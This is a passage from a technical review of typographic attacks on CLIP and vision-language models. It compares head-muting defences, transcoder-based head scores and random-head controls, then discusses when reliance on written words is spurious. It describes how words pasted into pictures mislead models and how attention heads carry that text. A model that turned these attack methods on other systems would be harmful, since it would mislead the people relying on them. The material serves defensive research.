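For each patch, the score is the attention weight times the distance between the patch's value vector and the head's output. It doesn't depend on what the value vector represents. The lottery argument concerns individual features, but the head scores probably reflect just how much the head attends to text patches and how unusual their contents are. That would also explain why the scores are so stable. For ViT-B/16, four random seeds gave the same results to within a tenth of a point on every test set.

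For each encoder, the search uses 1,280 pictures and takes less than a minute on one processor. It covers only the last 20% of layers and by default selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. It selects 15 heads in ViT-H/14. Liu and colleagues then apply the intervention from Dyslexify at full strength, so the class token takes nothing from the patches in these heads. Object accuracy on RTA-100 rises from 53.4% to 76.2%, and the text confusion rate falls from 42.0% to 14.4%.

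This method doesn't search layer 6, which contains Dyslexify's highest-scoring head in ViT-B. Muting a few heads near the end of the model still works about as well for ViT-B/16, which is consistent with the earlier head affecting the embedding mainly through later ones.

### A dictionary for every head

The preprint trains a transcoder for each attention layer in the last 20% of the encoder. Each head has its own set of features, which depend only on that head's output. A shared decoder then predicts what the whole layer adds to the residual stream. Write *x*₁ to *x*ₕ for the outputs of the heads. The model is

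$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big([W_1 x_1, \dots, W_h x_h] + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \bar{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between *ō* and what the layer adds. For each token, only the 128 strongest features in the layer stay active. The target is a fixed linear function of the heads' outputs, so this method is closer to an autoencoder than MLP transcoders are.

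Keeping the heads separate makes the prediction error about a fifth larger than with an ordinary dictionary for the whole layer, but every feature then belongs to one head. The ordinary dictionary's features drew on many heads, and the largest contributor supplied only 10% to 14%, barely more than chance.

The preprint then asks what kind of images activate a feature. It borrows a measure from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Their method collects the images that most strongly activate a component of a network and embeds them with a model such as CLIP. One use of these embeddings is to judge how easy the component is to interpret. For a feature whose *N* top images have embeddings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the Clarity Score is their average pairwise cosine:

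$$C = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

The score is high when a feature's top images are all similar, as they are for a feature that responds to Siamese cats. It is low for a feature that responds to writing, because a bottle label, a book cover and a watermarked photograph have little in common besides the writing.

In layer 10 of ViT-B/16, one feature in head 7 has a text attribution score of 0.92 and a Clarity Score of 0.23. Features of this kind respond to product labels, stock-photo watermarks and engraved plaques, and their attribution falls on the letters. A feature in head 4 of the same layer has a text attribution score of 0.07 and a Clarity Score of 0.70, and its top images show one kind of object. The preprint also shows features for mallards and for film cameras elsewhere in the encoders. These examples come from the extremes of both scores, so they don't show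 how clearly a typical feature can be classed as a script detector or an object detector.

A low Clarity Score is ambiguous by itself, since a feature that responds to several unrelated objects would also have one. The text attribution score helps resolve the ambiguity. In all 29 late layers examined across five encoders, heads with low clarity tended to have high text attribution. The preprint calls heads with low clarity and high text attribution "lexical" and leaves those in the middle of the range unclassified.

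Lexical heads also differ. On a picture of a boar with the word "cauliflower", head 7 in layer 10 picked out the word, while head 11 in layer 11 covered only part of it. On a picture of a melon with the word "pot", head 11 picked out the word and head 7 did not.

### How the defences compare

The preprint mutes the selected heads the same way the ECCV paper does. It compares the results with those of Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify on five encoders, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The table gives average object accuracy in per cent.

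| Defence | ImageNet-100, clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | ImageNet-100 with added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Heads with low clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Heads with high text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
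| Low clarity, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| High text attribution, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

Selecting heads by clarity gives by far the best result on Disentangling but loses 1.0 point on clean pictures. Most of that loss comes from ViT-bigG/14, which drops 3.3 points, while the other encoders drop less than one.

The research group produced all the numbers in the table, including those for competing methods. Hufe and colleagues' published results for Dyslexify on the same encoders average 68.5% on RTA-100, 70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on the PAINT photographs, all higher than in the group's rerun. Their published figure for the PAINT photographs is also higher than those of the preprint's methods. An earlier rerun of Dyslexify, in the ECCV paper, gave 67.6% on Disentangling instead of 63.7%.

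The photographs also differed slightly between rows. On Disentangling, the percentages for the undefended encoders and the preprint's own methods fit a set of 160 photographs, while those for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify fit 180. On PAINT, the percentages for these two groups fit 110 and 103 photographs, respectively. The smaller Disentangling set doesn't seem to be easier, since the undefended encoders average 45.6% on it, compared with 51.3% in the ECCV paper. Still, the gap between 67.8% and 82.4% may not be accurate.

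The ECCV paper compares the methods more cleanly, because its percentages are consistent with the same 180 photographs for every method. Random directions reach 78.7% on Disentangling, compared with 67.8% for Defense-Prefix and 67.6% for Dyslexify, so the advantage over the older methods seems real. But training a dictionary adds little to the defence, since random directions also score 71.7% on RTA-100, slightly above both of the preprint's selections.

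The gated variant mutes a head only when it is unusually active. The preprint measures the length φ of what each selected head adds to the class token, and records its mean μ and standard deviation σ on ordinary pictures without text. It then mutes the head for a new picture only if

$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

With the gate, selection by clarity lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 0.2 points instead of 1.0 and keeps most of the gain. The gate works because many of these heads add more to the class token when a picture contains writing. Similarly, Hufe and colleagues found that one head shifted its attention towards the patches. Choosing θ required attacked pictures with known labels, so selection by clarity is fully label-free only without the gate.

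The preprint acknowledges that its defence impairs some legitimate reading, but neither paper measured how much reading ability the muted encoders lose. Dyslexify roughly halved ViT-B's accuracy on cropped words, so the loss could be large here too.

### Do the scores find the right heads?

The preprint also reports how much object accuracy under attack improved when each late head in ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 was muted on its own. A useful score should rank the heads in roughly the same order as this test. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation.

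| How the heads are ranked | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, separate features for each head | 0.712 | 0.404 |
| Clarity, one dictionary for the layer | 0.494 | 0.116 |
| Text attribution, separate features for each head | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Text attribution, one dictionary for the layer | 0.576 | 0.340 |
| Plain gradient ratio, no dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 |

The gradient ratio compares text patches with other patches without using learned features. It ranks heads better than the text attribution score does in both encoders, and in ViT-H/14 it does as well as the best version of the Clarity Score. Anyone who only wants to find heads to mute therefore doesn't need a dictionary of learned features. Separate features for each head matter mainly for the Clarity Score, which gets much worse without them. The best correlation for ViT-H/14 is only about 0.4, so these scores are a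 rough guide to which of its heads matter most.

Retraining the dictionaries for ViT-B/16 with two other random seeds hardly changed the ranking by clarity, with correlations of at least 0.989. This partly answers Shabalin and Piotrowski's concern, but the ranking uses averages over all of a head's features, and individual features could still differ between runs.

### Script or legible words?

The preprint tested what the text attribution score responds to by replacing the words at the edges of the pictures with scrambled letter shapes. The heads ranked in a similar order to the one found with real words, with a correlation of 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in ViT-H/14. The score therefore responds to script even when it is unreadable.

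In ViT-B/16, the score may not require script. Ranking heads using a blank or solid strip at the edge of the picture predicted their effects with a correlation of about 0.55, almost as good as the 0.569 for real words, so some of this encoder's supposed reading heads may respond to anything at the edge. In ViT-H/14, strips without letters gave correlations of at most 0.175, so the score there does depend on something like writing.

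A head that responds to all script might still use different features to pass on which word it is. The preprint found some evidence for this when it scored features on pictures with 100 different words. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, 69% of the features that responded to text had the same word on at least half of the ten images that activated them most. The preprint also tried to locate writing with a single average direction for each head, but this direction ranked a text patch above another patch only 37% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Directions for individual features did so 74% to 92% of the time.

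These results fit the drop in reading that Hufe and colleagues measured after ablation. A head can be a script detector on average while its individual features distinguish many words. A feature that responds most to one word could be responding to a few of that word's letters or to its overall shape, and the 100-word test doesn't separate these possibilities.

### When the same word appears in many pictures

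The Clarity Score tracks the heads' measured effects less well on pictures with added words, which the preprint drew from a set of only five. In ViT-B/16, the correlation fell from 0.611 on pictures without added words to 0.166 on pictures with them, and in ViT-H/14 it fell from 0.280 to zero.

This happens because CLIP can read text. When a feature responds to one of the five words, its top images all contain that word. CLIP gives these images similar embeddings because of the word, so the feature looks as coherent as one for Siamese cats. The preprint justifies the score by saying that CLIP's training aligns embeddings by visible content rather than by the shapes of letters, but this isn't entirely true, which is why typographic attacks work.

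Embedding the same top images with DINOv2, which learned without captions, solved the problem and gave correlations of 0.592 and 0.284 with the five-word set. The features' top images were still informative, and the error came from using CLIP to compare them. The problem is smaller with ordinary photographs because they contain a large variety of words.

### Muting random heads

The preprint adds a control that the Dyslexify experiments lacked. For each encoder, the control mutes 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each as large as the set selected by clarity. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on ImageNet-100 with added words and on clean pictures.

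| Encoder | Selected by clarity, attacked | Random average, attacked | Best of 20, attacked | Selected by clarity, clean | Random average, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

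The effect of muting random heads varies widely. In ViT-bigG/14, it ranged from a loss of 45.6 points to a gain of 12.6, only 0.2 points less than the gain from muting the heads selected by clarity. A comparison with a single random set could therefore be misleading. On average, muting the selected heads works clearly better, and it also does much less damage on clean pictures.

Muting random heads in ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 helps on average, so some of the gain there may not depend on finding the right heads. The best random sets may also include several lexical heads, but the preprint doesn't report how much they overlapped with its selections. For ViT-bigG/14, text attribution is the better way to choose heads, with a gain of 18.0 points and a loss of 0.7 points in clean accuracy.

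### From CLIP to chat models

Liu and colleagues also applied their method to the image encoders of seven chat models from three families. They tested the models on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Most of the models have no class token, so the researchers measured attribution at the first visual token, in the top-left corner of the picture. They then set the selected heads' outputs to zero for all tokens. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the easy, medium and hard questions.

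| Model | Unchanged | Heads removed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.95 | 63.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11 | 71.69 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 64.98 | 66.11 | 1.13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.24 | 58.47 | 0.23 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07 | 53.08 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.35 | 46.07 | 1.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.24 | 49.78 | 1.53 |

These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to the added text. In the preprint's version of the test, Gemma 3 12B answers 94.6% of questions correctly on clean pictures and 49.9% on the easy attacked ones. Removing the heads raises accuracy on the attacked pictures to 52.3%. In ViT-B/16, by contrast, muting the heads selected by text attribution restores almost all the accuracy lost to added words on ImageNet-100.

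Even the small gain in Gemma 3 12B may have little to do with choosing the right heads. Removing an equally large random set worked just as well on the easy and medium questions. On the hard ones, removing the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166 than removing the random set. The comparison uses a single random draw, and the preprint does not claim that its selection is better than chance in these models.

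The most likely explanation for the small effect is that these language models, like LLaVA's, receive the patch tokens themselves. Removing late heads removes what those heads would have added to the patch tokens, but the residual stream still contains what earlier layers added, and the language model can probably recover the word from that.

The method may also be selecting the wrong heads, because the top-left token is a doubtful substitute for a class token. Tokens other than the class token sometimes collect information about the whole picture, but Jiang and colleagues found them in plain areas, which could be anywhere in the picture. This might weaken the results for all three families.

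Removing the selected heads from InternVL3.5 changes almost nothing. The preprint suggests that this may be due to how this family passes visual tokens to its language model. It also reports that two training runs of the dictionaries for InternVL3.5-8B selected different sets of heads, with an overlap of only 0.25 in the deepest layer. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the two runs selected nearly the same heads. InternVL3.5 may have no small group of heads that handles text, or it may have one that this method can't find.

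## When reliance on written words is spurious

A head that passes on the word "iPod" misleads CLIP when the word is on a note stuck to an apple. The same head could help CLIP recognise a closed iPod box. Whether the head's effect is a fault therefore depends on CLIP's task, so you can't tell by looking inside the encoder.

### Information, use and spurious use

To call a model's response to a written word spurious is to make three claims:

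- The encoder contains information about the word. A linear probe can establish this.
- The prediction uses that information. This takes an intervention, such as ablating a head or changing the word in the picture.
- The word doesn't bear on the right answer. This takes knowledge of the task.

You can test the last two claims together by changing the word, keeping the object and asking whether the right answer changes. Write *f*(*o*, *w*) for the model's answer to a picture of object *o* with word *w*, and *r*(*o*, *w*) for the right answer. The simplest case of spurious use is one where, for some other word *w*′,

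$$f(o,w) \neq f(o,w') \quad \text{but} \quad r(o,w) = r(o,w')$$

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) calls a model "counterfactually invariant" if its predictions don't change under such a swap.

The edit must change only the word. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) points out that added text can cover part of the object, so the model may fail because the object is partly hidden. SCAM controls for this with blank notes. *SwordBench* (2026) reduces the problem by using transparent lettering, such as "church" across a photograph of something else, which leaves the details of the object visible.

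A large change in the answer doesn't make a cue spurious either. In *SLANT* (2024), Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues pasted logos onto photographs and counted how often a model then reported a chosen class. One organisation's coloured logo made a model mistake a parking meter for a traffic light. But a logo that depicts a traffic light would also get a high count, and "traffic light" would be a reasonable answer. One of the researchers therefore checked the highest-scoring logos by hand.

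### Notes, labels, signs and watermarks

The apple with the "iPod" note is an easy case. Replacing "iPod" with "pen" doesn't change the object, so relying on the note to identify it is spurious. Relying on the note is appropriate when the task is to read it, because the right answer then changes with the word.

Brand names on real products are harder to judge. *Multi-Modal Reasoning Graph for Scene-Text Based Fine-Grained Image Classification and Retrieval* (2020) describes a classifier that combines a picture's text with its visual appearance. The classifier assigned 99% probability to the right kind of drink for bottles of vodka and root beer, although the labels showed particular brands. A vodka bottle relabelled as mineral water would still contain vodka, so by the strict test the label doesn't determine the answer. But vodka and water look the same through glass, so the label may be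 the best evidence in the picture.

Shop signs raise the same problem. *Label or Message* (2020) cites a 2017 experiment on 28 kinds of building, such as bookshops and theatres, in which adding sign text to a visual classifier raised its mean average precision from 60.3 to 70.7. Sign text is useful because shopkeepers usually choose signs that fit their shops, but a bakery would still be a bakery if someone painted "bookshop" over its door.

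A cue can therefore be relevant to the answer without determining it. When the swap leaves the right answer unchanged, whether reliance on the word is spurious also depends on whether the word is good evidence in the pictures the model will be used on. A sign over a shop door usually is good evidence, but a note someone wrote to fool the model isn't.

In a third kind of case, a word is good evidence in one collection of pictures and useless elsewhere. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that VGG16, a standard classifier, learned to use these watermarks to predict "carton". Removing a watermark doesn't change what is in the picture, and watermarks have no special connection with cartons outside this collection. But if test photographs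 from the same source have the same watermarks, as they may, relying on them would raise the classifier's score. You could then discover the problem only by changing the watermark or testing on other photographs.

| Picture | Question | Does changing only the word change the right answer? | Is the word good evidence? | Is using it spurious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple with a note | Which object is it? | No | No | Yes |
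| Apple with a note | What does the note say? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vodka bottle | Which drink is it? | No | Usually | Usually not |
| Bakery with a sign | What kind of shop is it? | No | Usually | Usually not |
| Carton with a watermark | Which object is it? | No | Only in this collection | Yes |

Statisticians who call every non-causal correlation spurious would include even the bakery sign's, because the sign doesn't cause the answer. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that few machine-learning researchers apply this definition. In the 65 papers they reviewed, researchers objected to correlations on four other grounds: that they are irrelevant to the task, that they fail on new data, that a person wouldn't use them, or that they cause harm. At least the first three objections apply to the watermark, but none applies to the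 bakery sign.

The encoder's reading heads don't follow these distinctions. The eight heads that Hufe and colleagues silenced in ViT-B supplied wrong answers on attacked pictures but right ones on pictures of single words. The researchers silenced the heads together, so this doesn't prove that each head did both. But the highest-scoring of the eight also responds to watermarks and copyright tags, which aren't attacks.

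### Measuring what a feature contributes to one answer

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) looked for unexpected cues without choosing them in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the class token after the last layer, with 30,000 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They then measured how much each feature contributes to a particular answer and compared this with what one would expect.

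The contribution of feature *j* is the drop in the cosine *y* between a picture and a caption when its activation *a*ⱼ goes to zero. Measuring this directly would take a separate calculation for every feature. Attribution patching estimates them all at once from the gradient:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The gradient gives the change in *y* per unit of activation, and the method multiplies it by the size of the change in activation. Working out the derivative, and ignoring a small constant in the encoder's last normalisation step, gives

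$$R_j \approx a_j\, c_j \big[\cos(v_j, t) - y \cos(v_j, x)\big]$$

Here *x* is the picture's embedding, *t* is the caption's embedding, *v*ⱼ is the feature's direction in the same space, and *c*ⱼ is a positive factor that accounts for lengths and normalisation.

The first term in the brackets is the logit lens score. The logit lens is an older method that measures how well an embedding made up of one feature alone would match the caption. Dreyer and colleagues object that it gives a feature the same score for every picture and doesn't account for how active that feature or the others are.

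The earlier four-axis example shows the difference. The apple with the "iPod" note had the embedding (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) and a cosine of 0.57 with the caption "iPod". If each axis is a feature and *c*ⱼ is 1, the scores for "iPod" are:

| Feature | Activation | Logit lens | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an apple | 0.6 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Looks like an iPod | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Reads "iPod" | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

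The logit lens scores the look of an iPod and the written word "iPod" equally, although the picture contains no iPod. Attribution gives a positive score only to the word. It gives the apple a negative score because the apple turns the image embedding away from "iPod".

The estimate can be far off for a large change. Removing the word from this example would lower the cosine by 0.57, almost three times the estimated 0.20. The error should be smaller in a real embedding, where dozens of active features share the total.

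Dreyer and colleagues checked the rankings by deleting features, starting with the highest-scoring one, and measuring how fast the cosine fell. They also turned every feature off and restored them one by one. Attribution ranked the features better than the logit lens in both tests. Multiplying the logit lens score by the activation did about as well as attribution for deletion, but often worse for restoration, where interactions seem to matter more.

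When the researchers averaged attributions over 500 random pictures instead of pictures of the relevant class, every method that relied on pictures got much worse. The logit lens uses no pictures, so it was unaffected and did best in this test. Attribution is therefore the better choice only if you have suitable examples.

### Looking for features that matter but don't match

To find out what a feature responds to, Dreyer and colleagues collected the pictures that activated it most and averaged their embeddings from a second model, MobileCLIP. Write *m*ⱼ for this average. The match between the feature and a label with text embedding *t* is

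$$s_j(t) = \cos(m_j, t) - \cos(m_j, t_{\text{empty}})$$

Subtracting the cosine with an empty caption removes the part of the match that has nothing to do with the label.

In the first search, the researchers looked for features that had high relevance but matched every expected label poorly. They used the class names from ImageNet's larger set as labels, and strong activation as a stand-in for relevance. In ViT-L/14 they found features for clip art, video-game graphics and US states, as well as for photo captions, watermarks, car logos, and the letter O or the digit 0.

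An unexpected feature isn't necessarily spurious. A car's logo, for example, is good evidence of its make. The search could also miss the features behind typographic attacks, because MobileCLIP belongs to the same family of models and may match pictures of the written word "iPod" with the label "iPod". A feature that responds only to the word would then appear to match its expected meaning. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that MobileCLIP may have spurious correlations of its own.

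The second search avoids this problem by comparing a feature's relevance in a suspicious picture with its usual relevance for the class:

1. For each ImageNet class, take about 200 training pictures and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature's relevance to the class name.
2. Find pictures of other things that nevertheless have a high cosine with that class name.
3. Flag a feature if its relevance *R* in such a picture is more than three standard deviations above the mean, so that (*R* − μ)/σ > 3.
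4. Look at the flagged features by hand and work out what went wrong.

When the class name "crane" means the bird, a feature for building machinery contributes little to the score of most bird photographs. It contributes a lot to the score of a photograph of a building site, so the search flags it.

This search produced 232 cases in ViT-B/16. In 76 of them the class name had several meanings, as "crane" does, and in 78 it was a compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat". Another 57 involved spurious visual correlations, and 21 involved text in the picture.

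Two thirds of the cases therefore come from what the class name can mean. In these cases the image encoder may have recognised the picture correctly, since a building crane is also a crane. Written text accounts for only 9%, but the search used ordinary ImageNet photographs, few of which are likely to have another class's name written on them. The figure doesn't measure how easily an attacker could mislead the same model.

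### Better captions and trained classifiers

Some of these errors depend on how the caption is worded. Dreyer and colleagues measured how often a true member of the class scores higher than a misleading picture, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They started with short class names, then tried templates such as "an image of a…" and fuller class names. The table gives the change in this measure.

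| Type of error | Templates | Fuller names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text in the picture | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.04 in the first three rows and about 0.01 in the last. Fuller names help most when the short name is ambiguous, and no change of wording helps with spurious correlations. Errors from written text are more like errors from ambiguous names in this respect. That makes sense if CLIP treats "iPod" as meaning either the device or its written name. Dreyer and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that a short word in the picture matches a smaller part of a longer caption.

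They also compared captions with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings. The classifiers coped much better with ambiguous names and written text, but worse with spurious correlations. A classifier trained on labelled examples doesn't depend on the word "crane", so the word's other meaning can't mislead it. But its training rewards any feature that predicts the labels, even if the correlation is an accident of the dataset.

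The researchers chose the misleading pictures by looking for ones that fooled ViT-B/16 when it used captions. This puts captions at a disadvantage, so it is more impressive that they still did better on spurious correlations. However, this part of the test also included 50 artefacts already known from ImageNet, which may have put the classifiers at a disadvantage.

*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) reports similar evidence from an earlier experiment, in which researchers added symbols to chest X-rays and matched each symbol to a diagnosis. On the same measure, a network without image-text training scored 0.992 when the symbols agreed with the diagnosis and 0.012 when they contradicted it, so it relied almost entirely on the symbols. A network first trained on images with text, as CLIP is, also used the symbols but could often disregard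 them. Caption training thus taught CLIP to rely on written names, but may partly protect it against other shortcuts.

### Skin lesions and X-rays

Medical images make good test cases because the right answer doesn't depend on anything written on them. Hufe and colleagues added misleading words to photographs of skin lesions and tested WhyLesionCLIP, a medical model based on ViT-L, on the altered images. They then used their usual search to find the heads responsible and silenced them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

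| Test set | Clean | Clean, heads silenced | Words added | Words added, heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 84.10 | 84.40 | 62.10 | 81.40 |
| ISIC2019 | 77.80 | 77.47 | 55.19 | 70.92 |
| BCN20k | 31.99 | 32.49 | 19.65 | 26.46 |
| HAM10k | 35.66 | 40.20 | 19.48 | 24.42 |

On the Melanoma set, added words cut accuracy from 84.10% to 62.10%, and silencing the heads raised it to 81.40%. This reliance on words is spurious because writing on a photograph can't change a diagnosis. Melanoma was the best result of the four, with silencing recovering 88% of the lost accuracy, compared with only 31% on HAM10k. Silencing the heads also raised accuracy on clean HAM10k pictures by 4.5 points, and Hufe and colleagues don't establish why. The test sets aren't entirely independent of the choice of heads, because the researchers chose them using ISIC2019, which draws on BCN20k and HAM10k.

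They also trained probes to read added words from a related model for X-rays, WhyXrayCLIP. The probes did better than on the skin-lesion model. X-rays often have letters on them, such as an "R" for the right side of the body, and the researchers suggest that these markers in the training images may explain the difference. They didn't test this, for example by training a model on X-rays without markers. (The heading of one panel in their paper says that the probes did better on the skin-lesion model, but the caption and main text say the opposite.)

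The X-ray result concerns only the first of the three claims. It shows that the model contains information about added words, but the paper reports no attack on this model that would show whether its diagnoses depend on those words. Relying on an "R" would not always be spurious, either. Changing "R" to "L" can change the right answer when the question is which lung has a shadow on it, but the letter shouldn't matter when the question is whether the patient has pneumonia.

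Such markers can still predict disease. Bell and Wang discuss a 2018 study in which a network for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place at the edge of each X-ray. The token's position varied between hospitals, so the network could use it to infer how common pneumonia was among a hospital's patients. This cue would help on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but a doctor wouldn't diagnose pneumonia this way, and it could fail badly at a new hospital.

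Colour is a less clear-cut cue than writing. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on WhyLesionCLIP's embeddings to detect melanoma, and found that a reddish background made it more likely to classify a lesion as harmless. Making the images redder lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the embeddings along the direction for redness. After retraining, added redness lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

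But redness in the lesion itself can be a real sign of disease. Reddening the whole photograph also reddens the lesion, so this edit changes the object, unlike adding a word to the edge of a picture.

### What typography can teach us about other shortcuts

Written words are an unusually convenient shortcut to study because they take up a small part of the picture, software can find them, and researchers can swap one for another without changing the object. This is why blurring the text could work even better than silencing heads. Many logos have the same properties. In *SLANT*, Qraitem and colleagues reduced the influence of logos by masking them, or by averaging the model's predictions over ten crops of the picture, most of which would miss a logo in the corner.

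Removing text can also remove evidence that a model needs. When the same researchers cropped the images given to a model that detects hateful memes, it recognised fewer of them even when no logo was present, probably because the crops cut off some of the words. A meme's text is part of what makes it hateful, so a model that ignores all writing would be worse at this task.

Looking for class names isn't enough either. Qraitem and colleagues (2025) found that "senors" could push a model towards "senior" and that "J^P^N" could push it towards "Japan". Red and white graphics without any letters, which a text detector would miss, also pushed predictions towards "Japan".

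A written name can also produce a wider range of wrong answers than most other shortcuts. A watery background favours the few classes that often appear near water, whereas a model that reads can match any legible name to its caption, which gives an attacker a separate cue for almost every class. The Chinese watermarks on cartons are more like the watery background, because they predict "carton" by accident and don't name it. Findings about how CLIP reads "iPod" therefore may not apply to every shortcut that involves writing.

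Objects that appear together are harder to separate than an apple and a note. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a program that alters a picture until a classifier assigns it a chosen class. For "white shark", the program often added something like the bars of a cage, because many training photographs show sharks with diving cages. A picture taken from a diving cage is more likely to show a shark, so the cage is reasonable evidence in some collections. Removing the cage also means inventing the water and the parts of the shark behind the bars.

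Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, measured how unreliable such edits can be. He had image generators change the backgrounds of photographs and used other models to check the results. The edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed the check had changed the kind of background. Mistakenly changing the object can be worse. In an experiment with birds on land and water, he used edited pictures to train a model to ignore the background. When 5% of the edits also swapped the bird but kept its old label, accuracy on the hardest group of pictures fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

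The same experiment shows how shortcuts can interact. Some of the pictures had a stock-photo watermark, and in training both the watermark and the background usually appeared with one kind of bird. In Alavi's simplified model, the classifier adds up the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bird and the background each contribute 2 points towards the right answer, and the watermark contributes 3 towards the wrong one. The total is +1, and the answer is right. If training removes the model's reliance on the background, the total becomes −1, and the answer is wrong because the watermark outweighs the bird.

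The real photographs followed this pattern. Training a model to ignore the background lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Training it to ignore the watermark lowered its accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Removing both shortcuts raised accuracy on the hardest group from 66.5% to 98.2%.

Silencing CLIP's reading heads could do similar harm. In a photograph of a delivery van parked on a beach, the lettering on the van might keep CLIP from basing its answer on the background. Dyslexify reports average accuracy on ordinary pictures, which could hide such errors.
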